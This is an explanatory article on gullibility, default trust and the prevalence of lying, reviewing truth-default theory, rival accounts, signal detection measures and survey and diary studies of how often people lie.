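# Gullibility and how often people lie: how default trust decides which fakes succeed

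## Trust, gullibility and the two ways of misjudging a speaker

Gullibility is a tendency to believe when the available evidence should have prompted doubt. Psychologists and philosophers study it alongside default trust, the much more ordinary habit of accepting what someone says unless there is a reason to doubt it. Default trust gives people most of their knowledge of things they have not seen for themselves, such as when a train leaves or when they were born. Most of what people say is honest, so the habit usually leads to true beliefs, but it also lets some lies through. How many lies get through, and whom they harm, depends on how often people lie in a given setting, how well listeners can tell a lie from a truth, and how much harm comes from doubting someone honest.

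Stanford researchers David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock examined more than 3,000 messages that mobile dating app users had sent to a match before meeting in person. One user called off a date with several apologies, saying that a sister had just phoned and was on her way over, and that perhaps they could meet another time. The sender rated this message as extremely deceptive, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars examine the lies people tell on mobile dating apps* (2018).

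If the match believed the message, they would have judged sensibly and still ended up with a false belief. Nothing in the message was odd. Sisters do turn up at short notice, the sender offered another date, and a stranger has no way of checking a phone call. Senders also rated only about 7% of the messages in the collection as deceptive.

### Trusting, credulous, gullible, deceived

Trust is the broadest word one might use for what the match did. Rotter (1980), in *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility*, describes it as a general expectation that one can rely on the word, promise or statement of another person or group. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, in *Trust as a personal resource*, emphasize that trusting means making oneself vulnerable to the goodwill of others without being able to know in advance whether that will turn out well. The match was trusting in both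 senses and risked an evening.

Default trust is narrower, because it concerns how a hearer treats a particular statement. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, built truth-default theory on the idea that people passively presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the philosophy magazine IAI, Levine defends this habit by imagining a world without it, where people would have to assess the truth of every remark they heard and would get stuck in uncertainty.

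Credulity is a readiness to believe on thin evidence. A credulous match would have believed the story about the sister, and just as readily a claim that the sender had to dine with the king. Someone who merely trusts by default would have doubted the claim about the king.

Gullibility involves failing to respond to evidence. If the sender had mentioned two days earlier being an only child, the match had a reason to doubt that a sister was visiting, and believing it anyway would have been gullible. Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020), in *I should have known better*, included this idea in a 12-item questionnaire. Its items fell into two groups, persuadability and insensitivity to cues of untrustworthiness, and they checked the scale on scam victims and members of the Skeptics Society. Insensitivity to cues separates gullible people from people who are only trusting.

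Being deceived, by contrast, is an event, and a single instance is weak evidence about character. If 7% of messages are deceptive, then ten messages picked at random will include at least one lie slightly more often than not (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), and even a careful reader may find no sign of it. This is easy to forget in hindsight, because people tend to discover lies late and from outside sources. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes surveys in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie, and they mostly cited third parties, physical evidence and confessions. A fair judgment of whether a hearer was gullible therefore depends on what they could have noticed at the time.

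### Lies, deception and honest mistakes

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying. The most widely accepted one, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is that to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it.

This definition depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where a comrade is hiding. The prisoner names the cemetery, believing this to be false, but the guards find the comrade there. The prisoner lied, although his statement was true and gave nobody a false belief about the hiding place. A statement can also be a lie under this definition even if nobody believes it.

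An honest mistake is the reverse of the prisoner's case. Suppose the sister really had phoned and the sender had misheard her plans. The message would have been false, and it would have given the match a false belief, but it would not have been a lie, because the sender believed it. Many philosophers would say it was not deception either, because they hold that deception has to be intentional. A minority allow that one can deceive by accident.

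Deception means intentionally misleading another person, and lying is only one way to do it. People can also deceive by packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief, by wearing a wedding ring when unmarried, or by keeping quiet. They can even deceive by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She answers that her ex has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Another of the Stanford daters came close to paltering by pleading tiredness and an early start. The dater later explained that they had been a little tired but mostly uneasy about meeting a stranger late at night.

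Philosophers usually count only successful attempts as deception, so you have not deceived someone who sees through you. Researchers who count deceptive messages go by the sender's intent, so they include lies that fail. A few philosophers, including Roy Sorensen, would also count as lies some statements that nobody could believe. In Sorensen's example, a servant tells a caller that the piano music in the background is only the sound of someone dusting the keys. Such cases matter to the definition of lying but have little bearing on who gets fooled.

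### Four outcomes and two errors

A message is either honest or deceptive, and the hearer either believes it or doubts it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Hearer believes | Hearer doubts |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest message** | Correct: truth believed | False positive: truth doubted |
| **Deceptive message** | False negative: lie believed | Correct: lie doubted |

The names of the errors come from testing, where a "positive" is a finding that the thing tested for is present. Here that thing is deception, so a false positive is an honest message or person that a hearer judges deceptive, and a false negative is a deceptive message or person that a hearer judges honest. In this research, "truth" means an honest statement. If the sender had misheard the sister and the match believed the message, the case would go in the top left cell, even though the belief was false.

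The match who believed the invented visit missed a lie, which is a false negative, and bore the consequences. If the sister had been real and the match had dismissed the sender as a liar, the match would have wronged the sender.

### Discrimination and bias

In the usual experiment on these judgements, as Graham describes it, researchers record people telling truths and lies, most often in equal numbers, and play the recordings to judges. The judges know that some of the messages are lies but not how many. Two hypothetical judges each hear 50 truths and 50 lies. The trusting one believes 90% of the truths and 70% of the lies, while the wary one believes 50% of the truths and 30% of the lies.

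| | Trusting hearer | Wary hearer |
|---|---|---|
| Truths believed | 45 | 25 |
| Truths doubted (false positives) | 5 | 25 |
| Lies believed (false negatives) | 35 | 15 |
| Lies doubted | 15 | 35 |
| Correct judgements out of 100 | 60 | 60 |

The trusting hearer and the wary hearer are equally accurate, each judging 60 speakers in 100 correctly, but they misjudge different people. The trusting hearer believes 35 liars and doubts 5 honest speakers. The wary hearer believes only 15 liars but doubts 25 of the 50 honest speakers. Honest speakers and liars would both much rather face the trusting hearer.

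A score like this depends on two separate quantities. Discrimination is how well a judge tells lies from truths, apart from any general leaning towards belief or doubt, and bias is that leaning. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* measures truth bias, the leaning towards belief, as the share of all messages that a judge calls honest. By that measure the trusting hearer scores 80% and the wary hearer 40%. In Levine's own research the share has always been above half, so the wary hearer is unusual.

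The difference between the share of truths believed and the share of lies believed roughly measures discrimination. It is 20 percentage points for both hearers. Someone who believed 80% of the truths and 80% of the lies would have a strong bias and no discrimination, and would be right 50 times in 100. Someone who believed 90% of the truths and only 30% of the lies would be right 80 times. Real judges discriminate less well than the two imaginary hearers. Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled many experiments in *Accuracy of deception judgments* and found that people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They therefore believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, a difference of only 8 points.

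Psychologists can separate discrimination from bias more exactly with signal detection theory, a framework for judgements that people make on noisy evidence. It measures discrimination with d′ (read "d-prime") and bias with c, the criterion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists medical tests and verdicts of guilt among the theory's uses, and says that simple accuracy measures often confound discrimination and bias. Two people with the same accuracy can differ on both. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of two observers who are each right 80% of the time, one with a d′ of 1.68 and the other with a d′ of 2.36.

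The trusting and the wary hearer differ in the same way. If the task is to spot lies, d′ is about 0.76 for the trusting hearer and 0.52 for the wary one, so the trusting hearer discriminates somewhat better despite the identical score. The values of c are about +0.90 and −0.26, where a positive number means reluctance to call a message a lie. The calculation assumes that a hearer's impressions of truths and of lies each follow a bell curve. On that assumption, a gap between 90% and 70% takes sharper discrimination than a gap between 50% and 30%.

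### The base rate of deception

Equal numbers of truths and lies are convenient for an experiment, but few people live among such speakers. The base rate of deception is the share of messages, or of speakers, in a given setting that are deceptive. A judge's overall accuracy depends on it, by a simple rule that Levine developed with Hee Sun Park:

accuracy = (share of truths judged correctly × proportion of honest messages) + (share of lies judged correctly × proportion of deceptive messages)

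Among the dating messages, 7% of which are deceptive, the trusting hearer is right about 86% of the time (0.90 × 0.93 + 0.30 × 0.07) and the wary hearer about 51% (0.50 × 0.93 + 0.70 × 0.07). Among speakers who lie nine times in ten, the trusting hearer is right only 36% of the time and the wary one 68%. The two are equally accurate only when exactly half the messages are lies, which is the mixture experimenters usually choose.

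So the base rate of lying matters a great deal, but there is no single figure for it. Even within online dating, it varies widely. The Stanford researchers found that 7% of messages were deceptive, while somewhat over a third of people reported telling at least one lie. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Online Dating as Scientific Research* recounts work led by Catalina Toma, which found that about 81% of online daters misrepresented their height, weight or age in their profiles.

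*What Lies Beneath* (Toma and Hancock, 2012) describes how Toma's team measured the height and weight of 80 daters in a New York laboratory and took their ages from their driving licences. The daters had also rated the accuracy of their own profiles, and those ratings tracked how far the profiles differed from these records. The researchers took this as a sign that the inaccuracies were intentional.

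Even so, the 81% figure depends on how large an error counts as deceptive. According to CBS News, nearly 60% of the daters were off by five pounds or more on weight, 48% were off by more than half an inch on height, and nearly 19% gave an age that differed from their licence. A profile also counts as deceptive if any one of its three entries is wrong, whereas each message is counted separately. The 81% and 7% figures therefore don't conflict, and neither is much help in estimating the other.

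The count also depends on whether white lies are included. In *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence*, Levine, Docan-Morgan and Serota (2021) had 632 people record their lies for 91 days. Lies made up 7% of their communication, but almost 90% of the lies were little white ones, so other lies came to less than 1% of what people said. A few prolific liars told a disproportionate share of the lies, so a hearer's risk of being lied to depends on who is talking.

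How often people lie also depends on motive. Graham recounts an experiment in which Levine's team gave students the chance to cheat at a trivia game for money and then asked them whether they had. Of 126 students, 96 had not cheated, and all of them said so. Of the 30 who had, 18 denied it. The base rate of deception in those interviews was 14% across all the students and 60% among the cheaters.

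The match with the cancelled date faces the same difficulty. The relevant base rate is the one for last-minute excuses, which could well be higher than 7%. About 30% of the daters' lies were what Hancock calls butler lies, told to get into or out of a conversation politely. But to work out the base rate, the match would need to know how many people sent honest excuses as well as how many sent false ones.

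A hearer who wants to believe fewer lies can look for better evidence, for instance by asking a mutual friend about the sister. That improves discrimination and can reduce both errors at once. Often, though, the hearer has only the message, and can believe fewer lies only by believing less of everything. Among 1,000 dating messages, 70 of them deceptive, the wary hearer sees through 49 of the lies and the trusting hearer through 21. But the wary hearer also doubts 465 honest messages, while the trusting hearer doubts 93. The wary hearer therefore catches 28 more lies and doubts 372 more honest messages, or about 13 for each additional lie caught.

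## Whether people believe others by default

Most people lean towards belief. In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges believed more than half of what they heard, although they knew that some of the speakers were lying. Researchers make three easily confused claims about this readiness to believe. Truth bias is the claim that people judge most messages honest when asked. Levine's truth-default is the claim that people do not consider that they might be deceived until something prompts them to. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert goes further and holds that understanding a statement involves believing it, so doubt can only come afterwards.

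One of these claims can be true without the others. A customs officer who examines every declaration and concludes that most travellers are honest shows truth bias, but does not presume honesty. A hearer who normally presumes honesty might, after a warning, disbelieve a statement without ever having believed it. Gilbert's account rules this out.

### Suspicious hearers still lean towards belief

McCornack and Parks coined the term "truth bias" in 1986, according to Levine, in a chapter on deception and developing relationships. They treated it as a distortion that makes people worse at spotting lies. In 1990, McCornack and Levine tested whether suspicion could counter this bias in 107 unmarried couples. They aroused suspicion in people who were judging their own partners and measured how suspicious each person was by disposition. Both kinds of suspicion affected accuracy, and aroused suspicion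 improved it substantially under certain conditions.

Levine, then a graduate student, was more struck that even the highly suspicious judges still leaned towards belief, as *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* recounts. Levine at first attributed this to flawed or lazy thinking, and only later came to see the bias as useful wherever most people are honest.

Levine also changed his interpretation of the effect on accuracy. Kim and Levine repeated the test in 2011, and Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, concludes that suspicion makes judges get more of the lies right but fewer of the truths, and that the gains and losses average out. A warning therefore makes a trusting hearer more like the wary one, who believes less of everything but is no better at telling lies from truths. This lowers overall accuracy when most messages are honest.

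Some experiments don't fit this pattern. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) lists several that found little or no effect of suspicion on accuracy, and one in which judges recognized truths best when moderately suspicious. Some of the null results may come from averaging accuracy on truths and lies, which would hide opposite effects on the two.

People are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker than if they hear the same answer without the questioning. Levine calls this the probing effect. Only well-chosen questions, which draw out useful information, improve accuracy.

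### Whether distrust makes judges worse

Stel and colleagues suspected that distrust might make people worse at detecting lies. They reasoned that it leads people to think deliberately, and so to rely on mistaken beliefs about liars, such as that they avert their eyes. They showed 93 students eight recordings of people denying that they had stolen $100, half of them truthfully. Some students squinted as they watched, which had made people less trusting in a pilot study, and the others held their eyes wide open. On a scale from 1 to 7, the squinting students rated the honest speakers as more deceptive (4.15) than the liars (3.27). The wide-eyed students rated the liars as more deceptive (4.22) than the honest speakers (3.27).

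In a second experiment, 54 other students each watched one silent recording. Squinting students again rated honest speakers as more deceptive than liars (5.31 versus 3.19), but this time the wide-eyed students could not tell the two apart. The squinting students also named more mistaken cues after watching an honest speaker, and the researchers calculated that these cues accounted for part of the effect.

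Levine doubts both the result and the explanation. Judges who rely on behaviour usually do slightly better than chance, and training people to watch for the wrong cues has not pushed them below it. Averted eyes are a useless cue, so people who rely on them should do about as well as chance, not worse. To do worse, they would have to rely on a cue that strongly points the wrong way, or judge an unusual set of speakers, such as awkward honest people and smooth liars.

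Stel and van Dijk (2021) replied in *Response* that the earlier studies had aroused suspicion (uncertainty about someone's motives), whereas theirs had induced distrust (a negative expectation about those motives). They also pointed out that one of the mistaken beliefs is the opposite of what liars tend to do. Many people think liars move their hands more, but they tend to move them less, and 27.8% of the participants had mentioned hand movements.

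That answers Levine only in part. Most participants did not mention hands. The second experiment also used four recordings and about nine students for each combination of speaker and instruction, so one or two unusual speakers could have produced a large effect. But unusual speakers cannot fully explain the first experiment, because both groups watched the same eight recordings and came to opposite conclusions. Settling the matter would require a repeat with many more speakers. Both sides accept that distrust makes people worse at recognizing honest speakers.

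### Whether honesty comes to mind at all

The judges in all these experiments were asked about honesty. Asking whether someone is lying suggests that they might be, so these experiments cannot show what people do when nobody asks. David Clare, a doctoral student of Levine's, tried to avoid this problem in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014). He had 72 people watch recorded interviews about the speakers' lives and write down their thoughts, some before answering the usual question about whether the speaker was lying and others afterwards. Coders counted the thoughts that mentioned honesty.

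People mentioned honesty for 4.23% of the messages if they had not yet seen the question, and for 23.93% if they had. Clare then had 68 people each interview someone face to face and give their thoughts aloud. The person they interviewed was secretly working for the researchers. The figures were lower in this study, at under 1% without the question and 8.46% after it. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019), a later journal article, is about how rare such unprompted assessments are.

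Clare next guessed that high stakes might make people think about honesty. In a third experiment, 186 students watched a ten-minute job interview. Some believed that the applicant wanted a seat on a student advisory board, and others that she wanted a research assistant's job that wouldn't affect them. The students rated the board as mattering much more to their lives, but those who thought she wanted a seat on it mentioned honesty only slightly more often, an average of 0.81 times each against 0.72. Telling students to look out for lies had a clearer effect, raising the average from 0.57 to 1.17, out of about seven relevant thoughts per student. About as many students commented on the applicant's neckline (59.7%) as on her honesty (59.1%).

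Levine's favourite example of default trust comes from psychology experiments. Researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

However, people don't write down everything they think. A hearer might check a statement, find nothing wrong and not mention it. In the third experiment, Clare also gave the students a questionnaire about whether they had considered the applicant's honesty while watching. Even students who hadn't been told to look for lies averaged 5.26 out of 7, and across all the students, the questionnaire scores correlated only modestly with the written thoughts (0.33). The questionnaire may have put the idea into their heads afterwards, or the written thoughts may have missed some real doubts. Clare's experiments therefore show that people seldom mention honesty unprompted, but are weaker evidence that they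 seldom consider it.

### From presumption to judgement

Levine sketched truth-default theory in a 2014 article and set it out fully in a later book, *Duped*. *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (Targow, 2020), a defence lawyer's filing in a Californian murder appeal, includes the article as an exhibit. The theory describes a sequence that may stop at any point, which the cancelled date can illustrate.

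The match reads that the sender's sister is on her way and assumes, without thinking about it, that the message is honest. In most cases the match never questions this. But a trigger can make the match suspicious if it is strong enough to cross a threshold. Levine's list of triggers includes an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts and a warning from a third party, such as a friend who tells the match that the sender cancels on everyone.

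Levine defines suspicion as suspended judgement, a state between presuming honesty and concluding that someone has lied. The match now looks for evidence by recalling earlier messages or asking a question. If the match remembers that the sender claimed to be an only child, that may be enough to conclude that the message is a lie. If the search turns up too little, the match goes back to believing the message. Levine counts this return to belief as part of the truth-default, so the term covers both people who never considered deception and people who considered it but found no good evidence.

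This makes the default different from truth bias, which researchers usually measure by asking people to judge honesty, which prompts them to think about it. Levine expects people to believe an even larger share of messages in ordinary life, where no experimenter brings up lying.

What counts as a trigger depends on what the hearer already knows. Targow used the theory to argue that the trial court had harmed the defence by making it delay its opening statement until after the prosecution's case. During cross-examination, a prosecution witness denied knowing any of the killers. According to Targow, jurors who had not yet heard the defence's version had no context for doubting her. This is advocacy, not a test of the theory, but it shows how jurors could overlook a denial that would have made them suspicious if they had heard the defence first.

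A motive to lie is the trigger for suspicion with the clearest experimental support. Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020), in *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, asked 300 people, mostly students, to read a woman's statement accusing a colleague of sexual assault. Some first read that the colleague had been promoted over her and that the two had argued. Others read that the two worked together without conflict, and a third group read nothing about a motive. The researchers also varied whether the statement was rich, medium or thin in the kinds of detail that forensic psychologists associate with real memories.

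Without a suggested motive, at least 82% of readers judged the statement true, whichever version they read. When a motive was suggested, the figure dropped to about 50% for the medium and thin versions but stayed high for the rich one. Readers in every group rated the thin version lower in quality than the rich one, but this difference affected whether they believed the statement only when they had a reason to suspect a lie. This is consistent with people not looking for evidence of deception until something prompts them to.

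Street, a psychologist and one of the theory's main critics, argues in *ALIED* (2015) that the idea of a trigger is too loose. The list of triggers is open-ended, so a defender of the theory can call anything that leads to disbelief a trigger after the event. This objection doesn't apply to motives, because Levine named them as triggers in advance. But if people disbelieve a statement for no apparent reason, a defender can always suppose there was a trigger nobody noticed.

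### Whether understanding is already believing

Gilbert's claim concerns a much earlier moment, the instant a person takes in a sentence. He called the account Spinozan, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He associated René Descartes with the alternative view, that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to accept it.

In 1990 Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested whether people believe a statement as soon as they understand it or start out neutral. Participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, and after each one a signal showed whether it was true or false. On some trials they also had to press a button when a tone sounded, which left them less time to take the signal in. Interrupted participants later tended to remember false definitions as true, but not true definitions as false. If people started out neutral, interruption should have caused both mistakes. In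 1993 Gilbert and colleagues found something similar with crime reports. Readers knew which statements were false, but those who had to do a second task at the same time let the false statements influence the prison sentences they recommended.

Levine regards Gilbert's model as compatible with truth-default theory. According to *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, if both are right, disbelief takes deliberate thought. Gilbert's claim is stricter, though. In truth-default theory, a warning can end the presumption of honesty, but in Gilbert's model, as Street describes it, people can't avoid believing a claim at first, even with effort or advance warning.

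Later experiments found that Gilbert's result does not hold for all statements. Street cites Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), who argued that the evidence for it comes from situations in which people have no background knowledge and the statements are uninformative. For example, participants could not check the Hopi definitions against anything they knew, and learning that a strange word does *not* mean "star" gave them almost nothing to remember. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that are informative even when false, and Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) used statements that readers could check against their own knowledge. With these statements, interruption no longer pushed people towards belief. Street takes both studies as evidence that people can reject a statement as quickly and easily as they accept one.

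So at most, people automatically believe some kinds of statements, not everything they understand. Those statements still matter for deception, because liars often talk about things the hearer knows nothing about. The match, for example, knew nothing about the sender's sister.

### Truth bias as an informed guess

Street's own theory, the Adaptive Lie Detector account, does not assume that people believe others by default. It holds that people rely on information about a particular statement, such as how detailed it is, when that information is good, and otherwise draw on general information about the situation, such as how often salespeople lie. Because signs of lying are usually weak and most people are usually honest, listeners guess that the speaker is honest, and researchers record a truth bias. In support, Street cites experiments in which the bias shrank when judges could answer "unsure".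 People who expect lies should instead guess that the speaker is lying, and Street notes that police officers tend to do so.

*Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) tested the theory on 80 participants. The researchers told them about an invented study in which over 450 people had played a trivia game, had a chance to cheat and all denied cheating. Participants first learned how much four behaviours, such as a higher-pitched voice, revealed about honesty. Forty times for each behaviour, they saw that a player had shown it, guessed whether the player was lying and then learned the answer. The researchers varied how often each behaviour went with honesty, from 20% to 80% of the time.

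The researchers then told half the participants that the game was hard, which implied that most players had cheated and lied about it. They told the other half that it was easy, which implied that most denials were true. All the participants judged 80 more players, this time without learning the answers. When a behaviour went with honesty exactly half the time, and so gave no clue, participants judged 67% of the players honest if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. This gap shrank as the behaviour became more informative.

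Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows why this is a sensible way to judge. Let *v* be the share of honest players among those who show a behaviour, when truths and lies are equally common, and let *c* be the share of honest players that the context suggests. The probability that a player is honest is then:

*v* × *c* / (*v* × *c* + (1 − *v*) × (1 − *c*))

Street and colleagues fitted a model of this kind and estimated that participants treated the context as about 60% informative, which means a *c* of about 0.6 for the easy game and 0.4 for the hard one. With a worthless clue (*v* = 0.5), the formula gives 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. With a good clue (*v* = 0.8), it gives about 86% and 73%, a gap of 13 points. But participants may not have combined the evidence this way. A simpler model, in which people use only the more informative source, matched individual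 participants about equally well.

The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that people are always biased towards truth, and Levine reports never having found such a result. It is less of a problem for truth-default theory, because participants had just heard a third-party warning that most players lied and had to judge honesty on every trial. Nobody was therefore in the state that Levine calls the truth-default. The experiment also had no group that heard nothing about the game's difficulty. Street and colleagues expect that such a group would have behaved much like the people who thought the game was easy, but Levine would expect the same.

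The study of the assault accusation also fits both readings. Street could argue that the rich statement was a strong clue, so the suggested motive didn't affect whether readers believed it, while the weaker versions left readers to rely on context. Street would find it harder to explain why readers who were given no motive believed the thin version as readily as the rich one, unless a lack of detail is only a lack of evidence and not a sign of lying.

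Evidence about mental effort seems more promising. Levine writes that doubt requires "activation and cognitive effort", so people with a second task should doubt less. Street cites a 1997 study by Millar and Millar in which suspicious people judged about as many statements to be lies when busy as when not. That counts against the idea that every judgement of deception takes effort. However, these people were already suspicious, and becoming suspicious may be the part that takes effort.

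Some speakers may also be believed less readily than others. Markowitz, Serota and Levine (2024), in *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others*, analysed survey data from 116,914 people and found that most felt trusted, but that men, members of minorities in the United States, and people with less education or income were less likely to feel this way. The survey measured how trusted people felt, not whether others believed them. If hearers do treat these groups differently, they are using general expectations about speakers, as Street suggests, although such expectations can be mere prejudice.

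### How to tell a default from a guess

Levine and Street agree that believing others is sensible where most people are honest, and that people can come to doubt. They disagree about what hearers do before anything looks wrong. Street holds that hearers always draw on what they expect of the situation, so belief should fall steadily as they come to expect more lies. Levine holds that they presume honesty until something makes them suspicious enough to stop, so belief should stay high for a while and then drop sharply.

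An experiment could separate the two by varying how often speakers lie without mentioning honesty. Participants might play a game in which strangers give them tips, with liars making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the strangers, depending on the group. After participants had seen how some tips turned out, the researchers would count how often each person acted on new ones. They would need to analyze each person separately, because if people lost trust suddenly but at different points, the group average would still decline smoothly. They would also have to define a trigger in advance, because otherwise a defender of the default could attribute any loss of trust to one bad tip.

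Giving some participants a second task, as Gilbert did, would help distinguish the two explanations. If people believe first and need effort to doubt, distracted participants should follow more tips in every group, even where nine in ten strangers are liars. If belief is a guess based on experience, distraction should make people rely more on what they have come to expect, so they would follow more tips where most strangers are honest and fewer where most are liars.

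## How often people lie

People tell one or two lies a day on average, but a small number who lie a great deal pull that average up, and most people tell fewer. These figures come mainly from asking people to count their own lies in ordinary life, so they are a poor guide to settings where people can gain by lying, such as job interviews and insurance claims.

### A week of lies in a diary

The best-known estimate comes from *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996), in which 77 college students and 70 people from the local community kept records for a week. They recorded every social interaction that lasted ten minutes or more, and every lie, however short the conversation. They described each lie, gave their reason for it and rated how serious it was.

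The researchers told participants that a lie occurs "any time you intentionally try to mislead someone". This definition covers all deception, including gestures and misleading truths. The only lie participants could leave out was answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?" To encourage frankness, the researchers let them choose their own identification numbers and write "rather not say" instead of describing a lie.

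The students recorded an average of 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. Only one student and six community members recorded no lies during the week. Most of the lies were small, and people often pretended to like something more than they did, such as a friend's muffins. About twice as many lies served the liar as served someone else, and these self-serving lies were more often told to save face than to gain money or convenience. Participants said they would tell more than 70% of their lies again.

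Other writers soon turned these averages into the claim that everybody lies once or twice a day.

### Why the average misleads

Serota, Levine and Boster tested that claim in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, using a 2008 online survey of 1,000 American adults. Respondents reported how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers. The average was 1.65, close to the average in the diaries. But 59.9% reported no lies, and 5.3% told half of all the reported lies.

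As a simplified version of the survey, suppose that on one day six out of ten people tell no lies and the other four tell one, two, three and ten. The ten people tell 16 lies in total, an average of 1.6 each, but seven of them tell fewer than the average. One person tells 10 of the 16 lies, and without that person the average drops to 0.67.

The average is also misleading for listeners. If each of the ten people makes 25 statements that day, 6.4% of all their statements are lies. But the rate is zero for someone listening to one of the six honest people and 40% for someone listening to the worst liar.

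The six honest people still lie sometimes. In the diary study, about 95% of participants lied at least once during the week, and someone who lies twice a week will have at least five days without a lie. Serota and colleagues confirmed this by giving their survey to 225 students and asking those who reported no lies when they had last told one. In the past day, 28.9% of the students had not lied, but 92.4% had lied in the past week.

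A one-day survey also cannot distinguish a habitual liar from someone who happened to lie a lot that day. Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan's 91-day study could, because it followed the same 632 people throughout. It recorded 116,366 lies, or about two per person per day. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes within the same person for about 42%. Some of the heaviest liars in a one-day survey were therefore probably having an unusual day, so such surveys exaggerate how much of the lying is done by a few people.

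Even so, a few people lie often. According to UAB News (2021), about three-quarters of the participants in the 91-day study consistently told zero to two lies a day, while about 6% averaged more than six. The top 1% told more than 15 a day. On these figures, the 6% told at least a fifth of all the lies. But nearly 90% of the lies in the study were white lies.

### The same pattern in other countries

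*A Few Prolific Liars* (Serota and Levine, 2014) reanalysed a poll of 2,980 British adults that London's Science Museum had commissioned to promote an exhibition. Respondents reported telling a mean of 1.66 white lies and 0.41 big lies on an average day.

To decide who was a prolific liar, Serota and Levine used the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent, uncommon events happen. In a Poisson distribution the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean, but in the British answers it was far larger. The researchers removed the heaviest liars until the variance and mean of the rest were about equal. By then they had removed everyone who told five or more lies a day, 9.7% of the sample.

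Serota and Levine's procedure can't establish their conclusion that prolific liars are a separate population. If people's rates of lying varied smoothly, the answers would also be too spread out to fit a Poisson distribution, and removing enough people from the top would always bring the variance down to the mean. The cut-off also varies between samples. In the American data, the same procedure classed the 17% of people who told three or more lies as prolific.

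Wherever researchers draw the line between prolific liars and everyone else, the two groups differ most in their serious lies. The British prolific liars told about five times as many white lies as everyone else but 19 times as many big lies. They told nearly three big lies a day, while everyone else told roughly one a week. By these figures, the prolific liars, a tenth of the sample, told about two-thirds of the big lies. However, respondents decided for themselves which lies were big, and only about half counted calling in sick when well as a big lie.

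Daiku, Serota and Levine (2021), in *A few prolific liars in Japan*, asked 305 Japanese students the American survey questions. One student reported 150 of the 904 lies, and without that student the average falls from 2.96 to 2.48 lies per student. About half the students had little confidence in their count. When the researchers left these students out, the average was 2.14, and 7.2% of the remaining students still told 47.2% of the lies.

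Two other surveys found much the same. *Being honest about dishonesty* (Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere, 2014) surveyed students in Amsterdam, and Bushwick's *Big Liars Are Truthful about Lying* breaks down the students' answers. *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars* (Verigin, Meijer and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 194 online workers, mostly American.

| Survey | Average lies a day | Told none | Share of lies told by the heaviest liars |
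|---|---|---|---|
| Serota and colleagues, US adults | 1.65 | 60% | 5% of people told 50% |
| Halevy and colleagues, Dutch students | about 2 | 41% | 5% told 40% |
| Serota and Levine, British adults | 2.08 | 24% | 10% told about 43% |
| Verigin and colleagues, online workers | 1.61 | 39% | 3% told 38.5% |
| Daiku and colleagues, Japanese students | 2.96 | 37% | 11% told 59% |

The British respondents may have been less likely to answer "none" because they were describing an average day, while the others were counting their lies from the past 24 hours. Students also tend to report more lies than older adults, so the table can't show which country is most honest.

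More recent averages are in the same range. David Markowitz surveyed 205 people and found an average of 1.08 lies a day, again with a few frequent liars, according to Scientific American's *This Is How Often People Lie in a Day*. *A Qualitative Study of Truthful, Deceptive, and Mixed Interactions* (Cacuci, Masip and Visu-Petra, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Martinez and colleagues in which college students averaged 1.5 a day.

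Prolific liars may also be harder to catch. Serota and colleagues suspect that people who naturally seem honest lie more because they get away with it. Verigin and colleagues found a modest correlation (0.22) between how good people thought they were at deceiving others and how many lies they had told that day. But people who lie a lot may overrate their skill.

### Whether liars tell the truth about lying

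All these figures rely on people reporting their own lies, which they may forget, hide or not regard as lies. At the end of the diary study, the students estimated that they had recorded 89% of their lies, and the community members 92%. These estimates are only mildly reassuring, because anyone who hid lies in the diary could hide them again in the estimate. DePaulo and colleagues thought participants had probably told more lies than they recorded.

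Serota and colleagues tried to check self-reports of lying by also asking people how often others lied to them. Their 225 students reported telling an average of 2.34 lies in the past day and being told 2.79. The researchers took the similar averages as support for the self-reports, but acknowledged that students might be slightly undercounting their own lies.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because hearers miss most lies. In the diary study, students knew of only about 23% of their lies being discovered by the end of the week, and community members of only 15%. If the surveyed students had received 2.34 lies each a day and noticed 23% of them, they would have reported about half a lie a day, not 2.79. Perhaps people tell far more lies than they admit, or often suspect honest speakers. The surveyed students may also have counted lies from people unlike themselves, such as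 salespeople.

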